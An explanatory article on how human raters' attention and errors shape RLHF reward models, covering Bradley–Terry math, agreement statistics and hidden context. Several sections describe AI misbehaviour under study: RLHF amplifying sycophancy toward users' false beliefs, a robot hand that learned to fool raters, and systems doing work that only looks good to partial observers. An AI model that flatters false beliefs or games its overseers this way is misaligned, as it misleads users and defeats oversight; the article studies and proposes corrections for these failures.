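# How the quality of human feedback and the attention of raters shape what reward models learn

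## How human ratings train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of which answers are better. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and without further training it tends to reproduce whatever that text contains, including falsehoods and abuse. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but people can often tell which of two answers is better. RLHF uses many such judgements to build a reward model, a program that scores any answer by predicting what people would prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

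Researchers popularised the method in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI researchers applied it to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to the varied requests that customers typed into OpenAI's language models. This produced the InstructGPT models. People preferred the answers of one with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A year later, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models.

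Raters are the people, paid or unpaid, who judge AI answers. A reward model learns from their choices which answers count as better, so if raters favor polish over accuracy or click without reading, its scores can reflect those habits.

### From a click to a changed chatbot

In *Lecture 2* of his online course on RLHF, Lambert illustrates the process with a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. A language model produces two answers. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter the short, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the long ones. Answer B says the colour comes from the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". A rater sees both answers and clicks on A. The click records one comparison, a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

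Rating screens differ in how much they let the rater express. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, describes five-point scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no option for a tie. Ouyang and colleagues showed each rater between four and nine answers at once and asked for a ranking, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. Developers commonly discard most of this detail before training the reward model and keep only which answer the rater chose and which they rejected. Meta's Llama 2 team did add a term to the training objective that called for a wider score gap where raters had expressed a strong preference, but, as Lambert notes, the company dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. A chosen answer is also only the one the rater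 judged better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

The comparison becomes a training example. A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. The reward model scores A and B separately, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to raise A's score relative to B's. One comparison changes the parameters very little, but reward models are trained on many. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries, and the InstructGPT reward model was trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts. Over so many examples, the model develops a tendency to score certain features highly. Answer A is more accurate than B, but it is also more specific and more formal, and the rater's click does not record which of these differences influenced the rater's choice.

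In the last step the reward model takes the raters' place. The language model in training, known as the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer; the reward model scores it; and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The InstructGPT team ran this step on 31,000 prompts without any human ratings. They did not reward the score alone, because a policy under that pressure can drift toward odd text that happens to score well. Following the earlier work on summaries, they subtracted a penalty for departing from the starting model:

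reward = r(prompt, answer) − β · log[π(answer | prompt) / π_start(answer | prompt)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the policy gives the answer, π_start is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty also keeps the policy's answers fairly close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the new policy's answers and repeat the cycle. A simpler way to use the same scores is best-of-N, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

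So when a user later asks why sunsets are red, the chatbot may be a little more likely to name a mechanism, even though no rater saw that question.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

The step from clicks to scores needs an assumption about how the two relate. Most reward models rest on one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose that each answer has a positive strength p, and that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is A's share of the total, p_A / (p_A + p_B). A neural network outputs numbers that may be negative, so Lambert writes each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r). Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives

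P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that raters choose either one is one half. If raters choose A over B 80% of the time, the odds are four to one and the gap between the scores is ln 4, about 1.39. A 90% win rate corresponds to a gap of ln 9, about 2.20. Predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, and an answer's score is meaningful only relative to another's.

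For each comparison, training minimises the loss −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer). The loss is 0.69 when the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores. If it scores A higher by 1.39 (ln 4), the loss falls to 0.22 when the rater chose A and rises to 1.61 when the rater chose B. When eight raters in ten choose A, the average loss is lowest at this gap of ln 4, which corresponds to an 80% probability that A wins, so a well-fitted reward model reproduces the split in the votes. When a pair has only one vote, the model's estimate of the likely split has to come from similar pairs.

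Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". It gives each answer one score, the same for every rater. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can represent their choices. The score gap also does not depend on why raters disagree. An 80% win rate yields a gap of 1.39 whether the other 20% of clicks came from people with different needs or from people who were not reading.

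### Random error, systematic error and disagreement

A random error is a mistaken rating that doesn't systematically favour any kind of answer. For example, a rater near the end of a long shift might click the right-hand answer when they meant to click the left-hand one. On the next pair, the same slip might favour the opposite kind of answer. Casper and colleagues list boredom, fading attention and time pressure among the causes, and point out that paying raters per item gives them a reason to work less carefully.

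A systematic error pushes ratings in the same direction across many comparisons. Teachers make one when they give higher marks to essays in neat handwriting, as do raters who pick the more confident of two medical answers without checking either. Careful raters can make systematic errors too. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a robot hand from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object, because from that angle it looked to the raters as if it were reaching for the object. More raters looking at the same images would have made the same mistake.

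Raters can disagree without any of them making a mistake, because they want different things from an answer. One cook wants a recipe in five lines and another wants to know why the dough has to rest, so they choose different answers to the same question. Raters who find two answers about equally good may pick either, which produces similar disagreement in the data. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives examples from the data of Stiennon and colleagues in which raters split 11 to 11 on one pair of summaries and voted unanimously on another. The even split does not show whether the raters wanted different things from a summary or saw little difference between the two.

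Overall agreement rates are hard to interpret. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In the summarisation project, the researchers, who had set the standard themselves, agreed with one another 73% of the time, and raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Two raters would agree on about 73% of pairs if every pair had a right answer and each rater independently missed it 16% of the time. They would also agree that often if nobody made mistakes but raters split evenly on 54% of pairs and were unanimous on the rest. Systematic errors that all raters share increase agreement, so a high rate shows that raters are consistent but not that they are accurate. In training, random errors tend to narrow the gaps between the reward model's scores, while systematic errors can lead it to reward the wrong feature.

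### When a preference for style is an error

Style bias is a preference for length, formatting, confidence or tone beyond what these add to an answer's usefulness. For example, numbered steps make instructions for changing a tyre easier to follow, and a rater who prefers them for that reason is judging well, but numbering does not correct a step that is wrong.

Drawing that line is hard even for length, which is easy to measure. Stiennon and colleagues treated length both as part of the task, since a good summary has to balance brevity against coverage, and as a confounder, since their models had learned to write longer summaries. They limited the reference summaries to between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) and re-analysed the results with length held constant. After this adjustment, the rate at which people preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones fell by about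 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. This shows how much of the preference was associated with length, but not how much of that was a mistake, because some summaries may have been better for being longer.

Whether a preference is mistaken also depends on what the ratings are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension model, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every answer. Raters should choose as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them. OpenAI's early projects largely worked this way. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they themselves judged good, and Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants partly on agreement with the researchers' rankings. Under the extension model, a rater's preference for bold headings is an error only if the designers don't share it.

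In the evidence model, raters supply information that the designers lack. When the question is factual, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, raters should have relevant knowledge, and it is an error if layout or tone sways them away from the fact. When the question is what a community believes or values, such as which words people find offensive, raters should resemble that community, and their disagreement is part of the finding. Coyne reads Anthropic's early work as closest to the evidence model because the company mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

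Under the authority model, raters have a right to decide. Coyne compares them to a small legislature whose authority comes from random or representative selection and from the designers' agreement to be bound by the result. A considered preference for warm prose can hardly be wrong, because the raters' choice sets the standard, but a careless click is still an error because it doesn't express what the rater would have decided.

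Coyne assigns tone mainly to the extension model because, he argues, no fact settles the matter and companies have a legitimate interest in how their products sound. He assigns factual accuracy to the evidence model, and political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a disputed election, to the authority model. His treatment of style seems too quick for some cases. Whether numbered steps help readers change a tyre is a factual question that raters or a test with real readers could help answer, and Coyne accepts that raters may know more than designers about what customers want.

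A single rating usually has to serve several of these purposes. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne objects that a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. He suggests that this vagueness may partly explain low agreement between raters, but he doesn't test the idea. He proposes asking about each quality separately and choosing raters and checks to suit each one. That would cost more, and somebody would still have to decide how to weigh accuracy against tone when combining the answers into one reward.

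### Human ratings in 2026

Human ratings are now one of several sources of reward. In mathematics and programming, a program can compare a final answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) attributes substantial gains in mathematics, logic puzzles and code generation to such rewards, and contrasts these tasks with "fuzzy" ones, where no program can easily determine whether an answer is good. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says developers still turn to preferences for questions such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. Ratings therefore remain most important where there is no answer key to check them against and where style and substance are hardest to separate.

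Even on such tasks, a language model can rank the answers instead of a person, sometimes by applying a list of written principles, as in Constitutional AI. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the move from human to AI-generated feedback among the main developments in RLHF. Coyne reports that in initial studies AI ratings did about as well as human ones on benchmarks, or better, at much lower cost. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* is about learning from expert comments, and its experiments used a strong language model in place of the human expert. People are still involved, since they choose the principles and the AI rater learns what a word like "harmful" means from human writing.

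Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI ratings in the large companies' latest models is not publicly known, though professional workforces still produce data for the most popular models and some products collect choices directly from users. He says a smaller contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000, and that collecting this data is among the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, no open model comes with both its complete human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Companies normally keep their instructions to raters private; OpenAI published those for InstructGPT in 2022 but later took them down.

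*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose, including the instructions they give to people who produce training data. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque topics. Part of the fall may come from a different set of companies and a stricter test, since the 2025 edition made several indicators stricter, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Without the instructions, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company asked its raters to apply house style, report facts or follow their own taste, so they cannot say which of the raters' preferences were mistakes.

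## What careless and one-sided ratings do in theory

A user asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One answer is plain and correct. Another has neat headings and a confident tone but gives the wrong number of days. Suppose raters who read both carefully choose the plain answer 80% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model converts that rate into a score gap of 1.39 in the plain answer's favour. Now suppose 40% of the ratings come from people who don't read the answers. The effect on the reward model depends on how those people choose.

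### When careless raters click at random

If they click at random, they pick the plain answer half the time. It then wins 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of comparisons, and its lead shrinks to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. The plain answer still has the higher score, and would keep it unless every click were random.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove a general version. Suppose that a random fraction η of the ratings record the opposite of the rater's true preference. A model that fits those ratings perfectly predicts a win probability of

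P + (1 − 2P) · η

where P is the probability without the errors. Random clicks at a rate of 40% amount to η = 0.2, because half of them happen to match what a careful rater would have chosen, and with P = 0.8 the formula again gives 0.68. As long as η stays below one half, the errors pull every prediction toward 50% without pushing any across it. The theorem concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, but DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry loss, so the arithmetic carries over.

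Random clicks shrink the score gap between two answers most when careful raters agree most about which is better. If 40% of clicks are random, a pair that careful raters decide by 60 to 40 keeps about three fifths of its score gap (0.41 becomes 0.24), while a pair they decide by 99 to 1 keeps less than a third (4.60 becomes 1.35). The reward model still scores a disastrous answer below a mediocre one, but by much less than it would if all the ratings were careful.

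More ratings make a correct ranking of the two answers more likely. If every rater is careful, a panel of seven gives the plain answer a majority with at least 95% probability. If 40% of clicks are random, reaching that probability takes a panel of 19. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) bounds the error of a version of DPO that corrects for random flips. The bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η) and falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so holding it steady at η = 0.2 takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many comparisons as with no flips. Without such a correction, extra ratings do not restore the original gap. The estimated gap converges on 0.75, which is still enough to rank the two answers correctly.

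Simulations in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also suggest that learning can succeed despite a lot of random error. The researchers drew 300,000 comparisons from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them came out opposite to the noiseless ranking. The scaling trend they had found with noiseless labels persisted with a slightly looser fit, and they suspect that averaging out the noise takes more samples. The noise was relatively mild for such a high error rate, because under the Bradley–Terry model most reversals occur in pairs of nearly equal quality.

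When comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, the standard fitting method recovers the true scores given enough data, a result that *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) credits to a large body of statistical work. Comparisons can depart from the model when raters' attention is uneven, since raters spot an incoherent sentence at once but may miss a wrong dose. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the true gap between two answers by the attention raters give that pair. Equal inattention everywhere only rescales the scores, but learning which answer is better then takes at least on the order of 1/(attention × gap)² comparisons, so halving attention roughly quadruples that minimum.

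If raters' attention varies from pair to pair, the fitted ranking can be wrong even though the majority is right on every pair. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst. Raters barely notice A's advantages, so A beats each of the others only 60% of the time. They easily see that B is better than C, so B beats C 88% of the time. When each pair gets the same number of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A gets 120 wins and B gets 128, so B gets the highest score. More ratings of the same kind would not help, because these percentages already contain no sampling error.

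### When careless raters all prefer polish

If the same 40% instead always pick the polished answer, the plain answer wins only when a careful rater chooses it, which happens in 0.6 × 80% = 48% of comparisons. Its score gap is now −0.08, so the reward model scores the wrong answer higher, even though most ratings came from careful people and most of those people chose correctly. In this example, the order reverses once more than 37.5% of ratings automatically go to the polished answer.

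More ratings now make the mistake more likely. After 100 ratings, the plain answer would still be ahead by luck about 31% of the time. After 10,000, the chance that it leads or ties is about one in 30,000. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) gives the example of people who step on a bathroom scale to learn their height. Repeated weighing gives them a more reliable number, but that number still doesn't measure their height.

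Random clicks give a reward model nothing to learn, since no feature of the answers predicts them. Polish does predict clicks, and it does so on questions about rice, tax and grammar alike. A reward model that adds points for it will therefore predict new ratings from the same raters better than one that doesn't. In Xing's model, a consistent preference for some format leads to a fitted score of

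score = a · R + b

where R is the answer's true value, a is the raters' attention and b is the pull of the format. The Bradley–Terry model can represent such scores exactly, so a poor fit will not give the problem away. The order reverses wherever the difference in b outweighs the difference in a · R. Nor can the ratings alone show how much of a score comes from each term, which is one of the ways in which the same ratings can fit several rewards.

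### Why agreement does not reveal a shared error

Developers often check ratings by measuring how often two raters agree. If the plain answer wins a share p of comparisons, two randomly drawn ratings agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The table applies this formula to the rice example and to two panels with more raters who always choose the polished answer.

| Ratings | Plain answer wins | Its score gap | Two ratings agree |
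|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 80% | 1.39 | 68% |
| 40% random clicks | 68% | 0.75 | 56% |
| 40% always polish | 48% | −0.08 | 50% |
| 75% always polish | 20% | −1.39 | 68% |
| 90% always polish | 8% | −2.44 | 85% |

When 40% of ratings automatically go to the more polished answer, agreement drops and the two answers look equally good. Agreement rises again as that share grows. A panel with three quarters of its ratings decided this way agrees exactly as often as the careful panel, and one with 90% agrees more often. At that point, a developer who removed raters for often disagreeing with the majority would be removing the careful ones.

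Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed the same weakness by simulating a simpler task, in which a neural network learns to sort items into five classes. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels as a human might, and trained the network on 2,000 of the items. They tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the correct labels. When the errors were random, the network did better against the correct labels, because it had learned the real pattern and many of its apparent mistakes were errors in the corrupted test labels.

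The result changed when the simulated raters overused one label. The network learned to overuse it too, and where agreement was low enough, its score against the corrupted labels overstated its real performance. Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Where the real pattern was weak, the score could be inflated even with kappa above 0.8, a level that the field widely treated as a guarantee of quality. Reidsma and Carletta recommend searching the disagreements between raters for patterns. That can expose a habit that only some raters have, but if they all favour polished answers, their disagreements may not reveal it. Testing a reward model on new ratings from the same people can miss that shared preference too.

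### How training amplifies a small gap

Training can greatly increase the effect of a score gap as small as 0.08, which by itself corresponds to a chatbot choosing the polished answer 52% of the time, barely more often than chance. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies this effect for sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any trait of an answer.

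They start from the policy that would best balance a high reward against the penalty for departing from the starting model, which they call the base policy:

trained policy(answer) ∝ base policy(answer) · exp(β · r(answer))

Here r is the reward model's score and β is the pressure to score highly. This β is the inverse of the penalty weight, also written β, in the earlier formula for the training reward, so a weak penalty means a large β here. Under strong optimisation, the direction of the gap between two scores matters far more than its size. If the base policy gives the plain and the polished rice answers equally often, a 0.08 lead for the polished one multiplies its odds by exp(0.8), or 2.2, at β = 10. Its share rises from 50% to about 69%, and at β = 50 it would be 98%. The reward model trained on random clicks scores the plain answer 0.75 higher, which reduces the polished answer's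 share to about 0.05% at β = 10.

Shapira and colleagues express the change in any trait as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

E_trained[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base(g, exp(βr)) / Z

E stands for an average over answers, g measures the trait and Z is the average of exp(βr) under the base policy. A trait therefore spreads if, among the answers the base policy would give, it tends to come with large values of exp(βr). For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the right-hand side becomes

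p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of base answers with the trait, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among them, and m₀ is the same average among the rest. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base policy almost always or almost never shows the trait. If it gave the polished rice answer 1% of the time, the same pressure would raise that share only to 2.2%. Amplification is therefore strongest, in percentage points, where the base model was undecided.

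At low optimisation pressure, the trait spreads if answers that have it score higher on average than answers that lack it. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. At high pressure, a few answers with exceptionally high scores can outweigh the difference in averages. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, and it spreads at β = 0.2. At β = 1, the rare high-scoring corrections have more influence and agreement declines. The mean reward gap may therefore be misleading about the effects of strong optimisation.

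Best-of-N works similarly, but uses an answer's rank among the base policy's answers instead of its score. If U is the share of base answers that score no higher than a given answer, the trait changes by N · Cov_base(g, U^(N−1)). Only the order of the scores matters, so a lead of 0.08 has the same effect as a lead of 8. In the rice example, the polished answer wins whenever it appears among the N draws, which happens 94% of the time with N = 4.

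### From raters' choices to the reward gap

To trace the reward gap back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each such pair they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and they average over pairs:

B = average of ln[P / (1 − P)]

where P is the probability that the agreeing answer wins, and the base policy determines how much each answer counts. This is the mixed-pair bias statistic. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward model has unlimited data and flexibility, B equals the mean reward gap. A positive B then means that at least mild optimisation will increase sycophancy. In the rice example, with polish in the place of agreement, there is only one mixed pair and B is ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08.

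B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons, because log-odds grow without limit as a result becomes more lopsided. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so mild optimisation would reduce agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however high the overall win rate is. In practice it probably matters most for narrow majorities. If 95% of agreeing answers won 90% of the time, the other 5% would have to win less than once in 10¹⁸ comparisons to make B negative.

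If 40% of the ratings in the last example of a narrow majority were random clicks, the two win rates would move from 60% and 1% to 56% and 20.6%, and B would rise to about +0.08. Each pair would keep the same winner, but the average would now favour agreement, because random clicks weaken the strong objection to the worst agreeing answers much more than the mild preference for the others. The earlier result about random error therefore holds for each pair but not for averages over groups of answers.

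The link between B and the reward gap also weakens when no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They prove that the gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed pairs and δ limits how lopsided those pairs can be. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% (δ = 0.1), an average error of one percentage point subtracts 0.11 from B, which would be too much to guarantee the direction of a gap as small as the one in the rice example.

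This bias favours whatever the user believes, so it can be positive for people on opposite sides of the same dispute. Balancing a dataset between political camps would not remove it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to favour the answer that repeats it.

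### A test on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues did test whether reward models tilt toward agreement and whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They used factual questions from an existing sycophancy benchmark and added pressure from the user. In one version, the user suggests an answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise, but admits to being unsure. In the other, the user challenges the chatbot's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate and correct any mistake. Three public reward models then scored the answers. All three were trained on human comparisons, and they ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

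The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the corrective ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and less common where it favoured correction. Over the full set of prompts, the second language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. This is consistent with the theory, but the comparison does not show that the reward tilt was the cause.

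The best-of-N result is good evidence that a tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. It is weaker evidence about raters, because the experiment began with finished reward models and never measured B in human comparisons. The tilt may also partly reflect style. Answers written to support a user can be warmer or more assertive than answers written to correct one, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts also fit the theory poorly. One example in the paper asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not really a false belief.

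The theory assumes that the reward model has infinite data and that the policy reaches the ideal balance of reward and penalty exactly. Real reward models learn from a finite number of comparisons and make errors of their own, which a policy can exploit, and limits on model size and computing power keep training from reaching the ideal policy. The 69% in the rice example therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not predict what a particular chatbot would do. Experiments that train models on deliberately flawed ratings can show how much of the effect remains under ordinary conditions.

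### A penalty for agreement

Since the trouble comes from agreeing answers earning too much reward, Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract the excess. On prompts that contain a false belief, the corrected reward is

r_corrected = r − λ · A

where A is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 otherwise. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)}

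with m₁ and m₀ as before, now for agreeing and correcting answers. If the polished rice answer were one that endorsed the user's mistake, λ would be 0.08, exactly the size of the gap, and the trained policy would return to an even split. Of all policies that are no more sycophantic than the base policy, this one stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It does nothing about sycophancy that the base policy already had.

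Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Shapira and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their own penalty, and they leave open whether its minimal correction preserves more of RLHF's benefits than cruder penalties do.

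A working version would need a reliable detector of agreement. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a chatbot can endorse one by leaving something out. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty also applies only where the user's belief is false, so a person or program has to know the truth on the questions where raters let a false belief pass.

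## Why ratings can fit more than one reward

Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons, each between a correct answer and an incorrect one. In 900 of them the correct answer is also more polished, and in the other 100 it is less polished. If the raters always choose the correct answer, a reward for correctness predicts all of their choices and a reward for polish predicts 90%.

If a quarter of the ratings are flipped at random, the reward for correctness predicts 75% of the new ratings. The reward for polish predicts 70%, because it gets 675 right of the 900 pairs where the two rewards favor the same answer and 25 right of the 100 where they differ. The gap between them shrinks from ten points to five. Only the 100 pairs where they differ help distinguish the two rewards, and those pairs now split 75 to 25 instead of 100 to 0. A hundred such pairs are still enough, since the chance that polish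 predicts at least half of them is below one in a million. With only ten, the chance is about 8%, and with none, no number of further ratings of the same kind would help.

Learning is underdetermined when the ratings fit more than one reward about equally well. For example, suppose a Bradley–Terry reward model gives an answer c points for being correct and p points for being the more polished. The 900 pairs in which the correct answer is also more polished split 75 to 25, which requires c + p = ln 3, or 1.10. The 100 pairs in which the correct answer is less polished require c − p = 1.10, so c is 1.10 and p is 0. Without those 100 pairs, any c and p that add up to 1.10 fit equally well. One such reward gives all the points to polish, so it would score a polished wrong answer above a less polished correct one.

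Errors that cluster in the 100 decisive pairs pull this fit toward polish, but random flips do not. If raters split evenly on those pairs, c − p is 0 and the best fit gives correctness and polish 0.55 points each. Raters would split evenly if half of them cared only about polish, or if nobody could tell which answer was correct and everyone guessed.

### What an even split can mean

Raters might split 50 to 50 on three pairs of answers for different reasons. The first pair is two good recipes for the same soup, and raters have no reason to prefer either. The second takes opposite sides on school uniforms, and half the raters hold each view. The third gives two doses of a medicine, one of them dangerous, and the raters don't know which. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers in each pair equal scores.

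When two answers get the same reward, training leaves their relative frequency as it was in the starting model. This is harmless in the soup example. In the uniforms example, the chatbot's stance then depends on what it happened to learn before the ratings, and in the medicine example, the ratings do nothing to discourage the dangerous dose. Asking the same raters again could help distinguish disagreement from guessing, since people with settled views tend to repeat their choices and people who guess do not, but most datasets contain only one vote per pair.

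Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat all of these as cases of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rating but does not reach the reward model. It may be the rater's identity, the instructions they followed or a lapse of attention. If z stands for the hidden context and u(A, z) for the value of answer A in that context, then

P(A beats B) = average over z of [1 if u(A, z) > u(B, z), ½ if they are equal, 0 otherwise]

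The soup comparison gives one half because everyone values the two options equally. The uniform comparison gives one half because each rater's camp decides which option wins, and the camps are the same size. For the medicine, z is a random error in each rater's estimate, large enough to outweigh the real difference.

Averaging raters' choices discards how much each person cares. In an example from the paper, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and it asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read something else. Suppose they make up 80% of customers and each loses 1 unit of value by reading the information, while each low-income student gains 10. Including the information is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average, but it loses 80%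 of comparisons, so the reward model scores it 1.39 below the alternative.

If low-income students gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4 and the chatbot would be right to leave the grant out, but the ratings would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method learning from comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data. Their proof assumes that each person always picks the answer they value more. Real raters probably choose more reliably when they care more, which would leave some trace in the ratings of how strongly they feel. But raters who read some pairs more carefully than others would leave a similar trace.

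If every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the others. This explains why the second-best answer came first in Xing's example of uneven attention. The ranking matches average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, but it can differ from average value when some answers are more divisive or harder to judge. Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences, so raters who want to influence the chatbot may do better by exaggerating.

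### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean score μ and a spread σ, and predicts

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer with a wide spread has muted results against every opponent. For example, if A's mean is 2 points above C's and both spreads are 0.5, A should win 99.8% of the time. If A's spread is 3, it should win only about 75%. The spread can thus distinguish two equally good soup recipes, which both beat a bad recipe easily, from two answers that leave raters divided or confused. It cannot distinguish division from confusion, because both widen the spread.

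The researchers tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained one model on each half and a third on the mixture, without labels showing which instructions applied to each comparison. The share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves account for (r²) was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings, 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings and 0.53 for the mixture. The drop shows that the method can detect a large hidden conflict. The value for harmlessness is harder to interpret, since all of those raters had the same instructions and the remaining 23% of the variation could come from disagreement, guessing or inattention.

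An ordinary reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness ratings preferred the harmful answer for 25% of a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on helpfulness ratings did so for 52%, and one trained only on harmlessness ratings for 4%, but the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to harmless questions. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range reduced the 25% to between 13% and 20%, depending on the version of the method, and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points.

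### When raters see only part of the work

Raters may also lack information about what a system did. A chatbot that searches the web reads pages the user never sees, and a program that works on someone's computer may leave only a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF learns from such raters. It assumes that they are attentive and, apart from ordinary Bradley–Terry noise, sensible. They look at the visible part, form a belief about what probably happened, and prefer the behaviour with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF does not account for these beliefs, so it learns a reward for work that looks good given what raters can see.

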